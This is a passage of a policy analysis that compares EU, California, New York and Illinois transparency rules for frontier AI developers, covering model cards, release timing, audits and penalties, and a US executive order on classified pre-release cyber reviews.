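- The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.
- A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and renew it at least every two years. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.
- The office can make rules, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

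The rule-making power could matter most, because the office could clarify an ambiguous term or ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the same model but adds an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee. It checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

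An auditor could compare a published claim with the internal record behind it, which readers of a system card can't do. However, the audit covers compliance, so a developer that followed a weak framework could still pass. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is less clear. The duty to have a framework begins in 2028, but the provision on transparency reports gives no date, so it seems to apply from 2027. For that first year, large developers would have to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. California already requires one, so the gap may make little difference.

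The table shows who sees what. The Illinois penalties come from an earlier, engrossed version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly.

| Law | Public documents | Documents for regulators | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training-data summary | Technical documentation on request; model report under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
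| New York RAISE Act | Framework; transparency report | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency report; framework and redacted audit report from 2028 | As in New York | $1 million, then $3 million |

### An experimental release under each law

None of these duties applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose that in early 2027 a large developer releases a model above the computing thresholds in the same way. It opens the model to the public as "experimental", publishes a short card three weeks later that mentions dangerous capability tests without giving results, and adds the results 12 days after that.

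| Law | Does the "experimental" label excuse it? | Is the delay a breach? | Is the thin card a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Not towards the public; possibly towards the AI Office | No |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Yes | Yes, until the results appear |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | Yes | Yes, until the results appear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not, though its exclusion is wider | Yes | Probably, though less clear in 2027 |

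Under the California and New York laws, a developer deploys a model once outsiders can use, copy or modify it, or build it into their own software. Both laws exclude making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes.

The developer could argue that it released the model to collect feedback, much as Google did in 2025, and that feedback is a form of evaluation. But most people would use the model to write code or answer questions, and a company that opens it to hundreds of millions of users is clearly offering a product. The exclusion fits a contractor hired to test the model much better than a free public preview. A court would probably reject the developer's argument, but the laws leave room for it because they do not define "primary" or specify whose purpose counts.

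The exclusion would not cover most restricted releases either. If a bank uses a preview to find flaws in its own software, the developer has made the model available to a third party for use, so the transparency report would be due before the general public can try the model.

European law has a different test. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines placing a model on the market as "the first making available" of it in the EU. Making it available means supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". A free preview from a company that sells AI services fits this definition.

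The act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities. A public preview has other purposes, and the exclusion ends once the model is on the market. The act's exception for testing in real-world conditions covers temporary tests of AI systems that meet specific legal requirements. Simply opening a model to everyone would not meet them.

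The state laws have no grace period, so a developer that deploys a model without a transparency report is in breach from the first day. This may already have happened in California. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and the model's card is dated six days later. If the model exceeded the computing threshold and SpaceXAI had not published the required information elsewhere, the company broke the law during those six days. However, the card's date could be that of a revision.

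In the EU, the public would have no legal complaint, because the act does not require the developer to publish its safety results. The AI Office might have one, because under the code a signatory should provide its model report by the time it places the model on the market. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can have up to 15 more working days if it submits an interim report without delay. Three weeks is normally 15 working days, so a signatory that followed this procedure could stay within the code.

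A model card that only lists the tests does not meet state law, which requires a summary of the results. Adding the results would be enough to comply, because the laws set no minimum length or level of detail. They also do not require developers to report the model version, number of attempts, human baselines or thresholds, which outsiders need to check a conclusion. The two short paragraphs on dangerous capabilities in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash might well be enough. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practices in these reports but does not require it.

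A developer must not mislead readers about catastrophic risk, which gives a short summary some legal weight. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a selective summary would be hard to punish unless it was clearly deceptive.

The state laws would therefore have changed the timing of Google's documents in 2025 much more than their depth. Google began regularly publishing cards on release day with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about six weeks before SB 53 took effect. The law did not yet require this, though Google may have been preparing to comply.

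It is uncertain whether the penalties will deter anyone. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, and SB 53 does not specify whether each day without a report counts as a separate violation. A company racing to release a model might accept the penalty, although a public case brought by the attorney general could do it more damage. The EU's fines are large enough to worry any company, but the EU does not require the document the public was missing.

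### The federal arrangement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

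Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a compulsory licensing system. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish any. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could go through the whole process without being tested for whether it helps people make biological weapons.

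The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It adds that earlier agreements giving a federal agency access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models did not provide for public transparency either.

By August the arrangement had become more secretive. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the White House intended to keep the framework itself secret. She also cited a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments.

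There is a good argument for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of which systems a model can break into would help attackers if it were published before the owners fixed them. Published test questions could end up in training data. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model, perhaps without its usual safeguards, if they trust the government to protect it. De Mooy, who opposes the current arrangement, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified.

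These reasons apply much less to the rules and outcomes of the review. De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined classified methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations. Developers cannot do this if they do not know which capabilities trigger a review. She also complains that there are no published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that have early access to restricted models. Customers that depended on Anthropic's frontier models also had no warning when an export control order made the models unavailable for 19 days that summer.

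De Mooy proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided. Congress would receive unclassified summaries, and the public would learn promptly when a review led to a restriction, and why. This seems a sensible compromise, since such facts reveal little about how the tests work. The UK's AISI has shown that a government can go further. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes the institute's figures on how often the model attacked outside targets in simulated exercises, and publishing them did not require anyone to release a working attack.

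Secrecy also makes the review impossible to judge. If a covered model later caused serious damage, the public could not tell whether the government had missed the danger, found it and been ignored, or never tested the model. De Mooy suggests that companies could be allowed to announce that a model had completed the review. Without published standards, though, customers might take that as proof of safety when it showed only that the company had given the government access.

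The federal process and the state laws can apply to the same model. Giving a model to the government for evaluation is not deployment under SB 53, but giving it to trusted partners for their own use probably is. The developer would then have to publish a transparency report that summarises how far outside evaluators took part. Whether the NSA counts as an outside evaluator is unsettled, and the developer could redact information to protect national security either way.

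Congress could remove the state duties. In June 2026 a bipartisan discussion draft proposed a federal AI framework that would temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.
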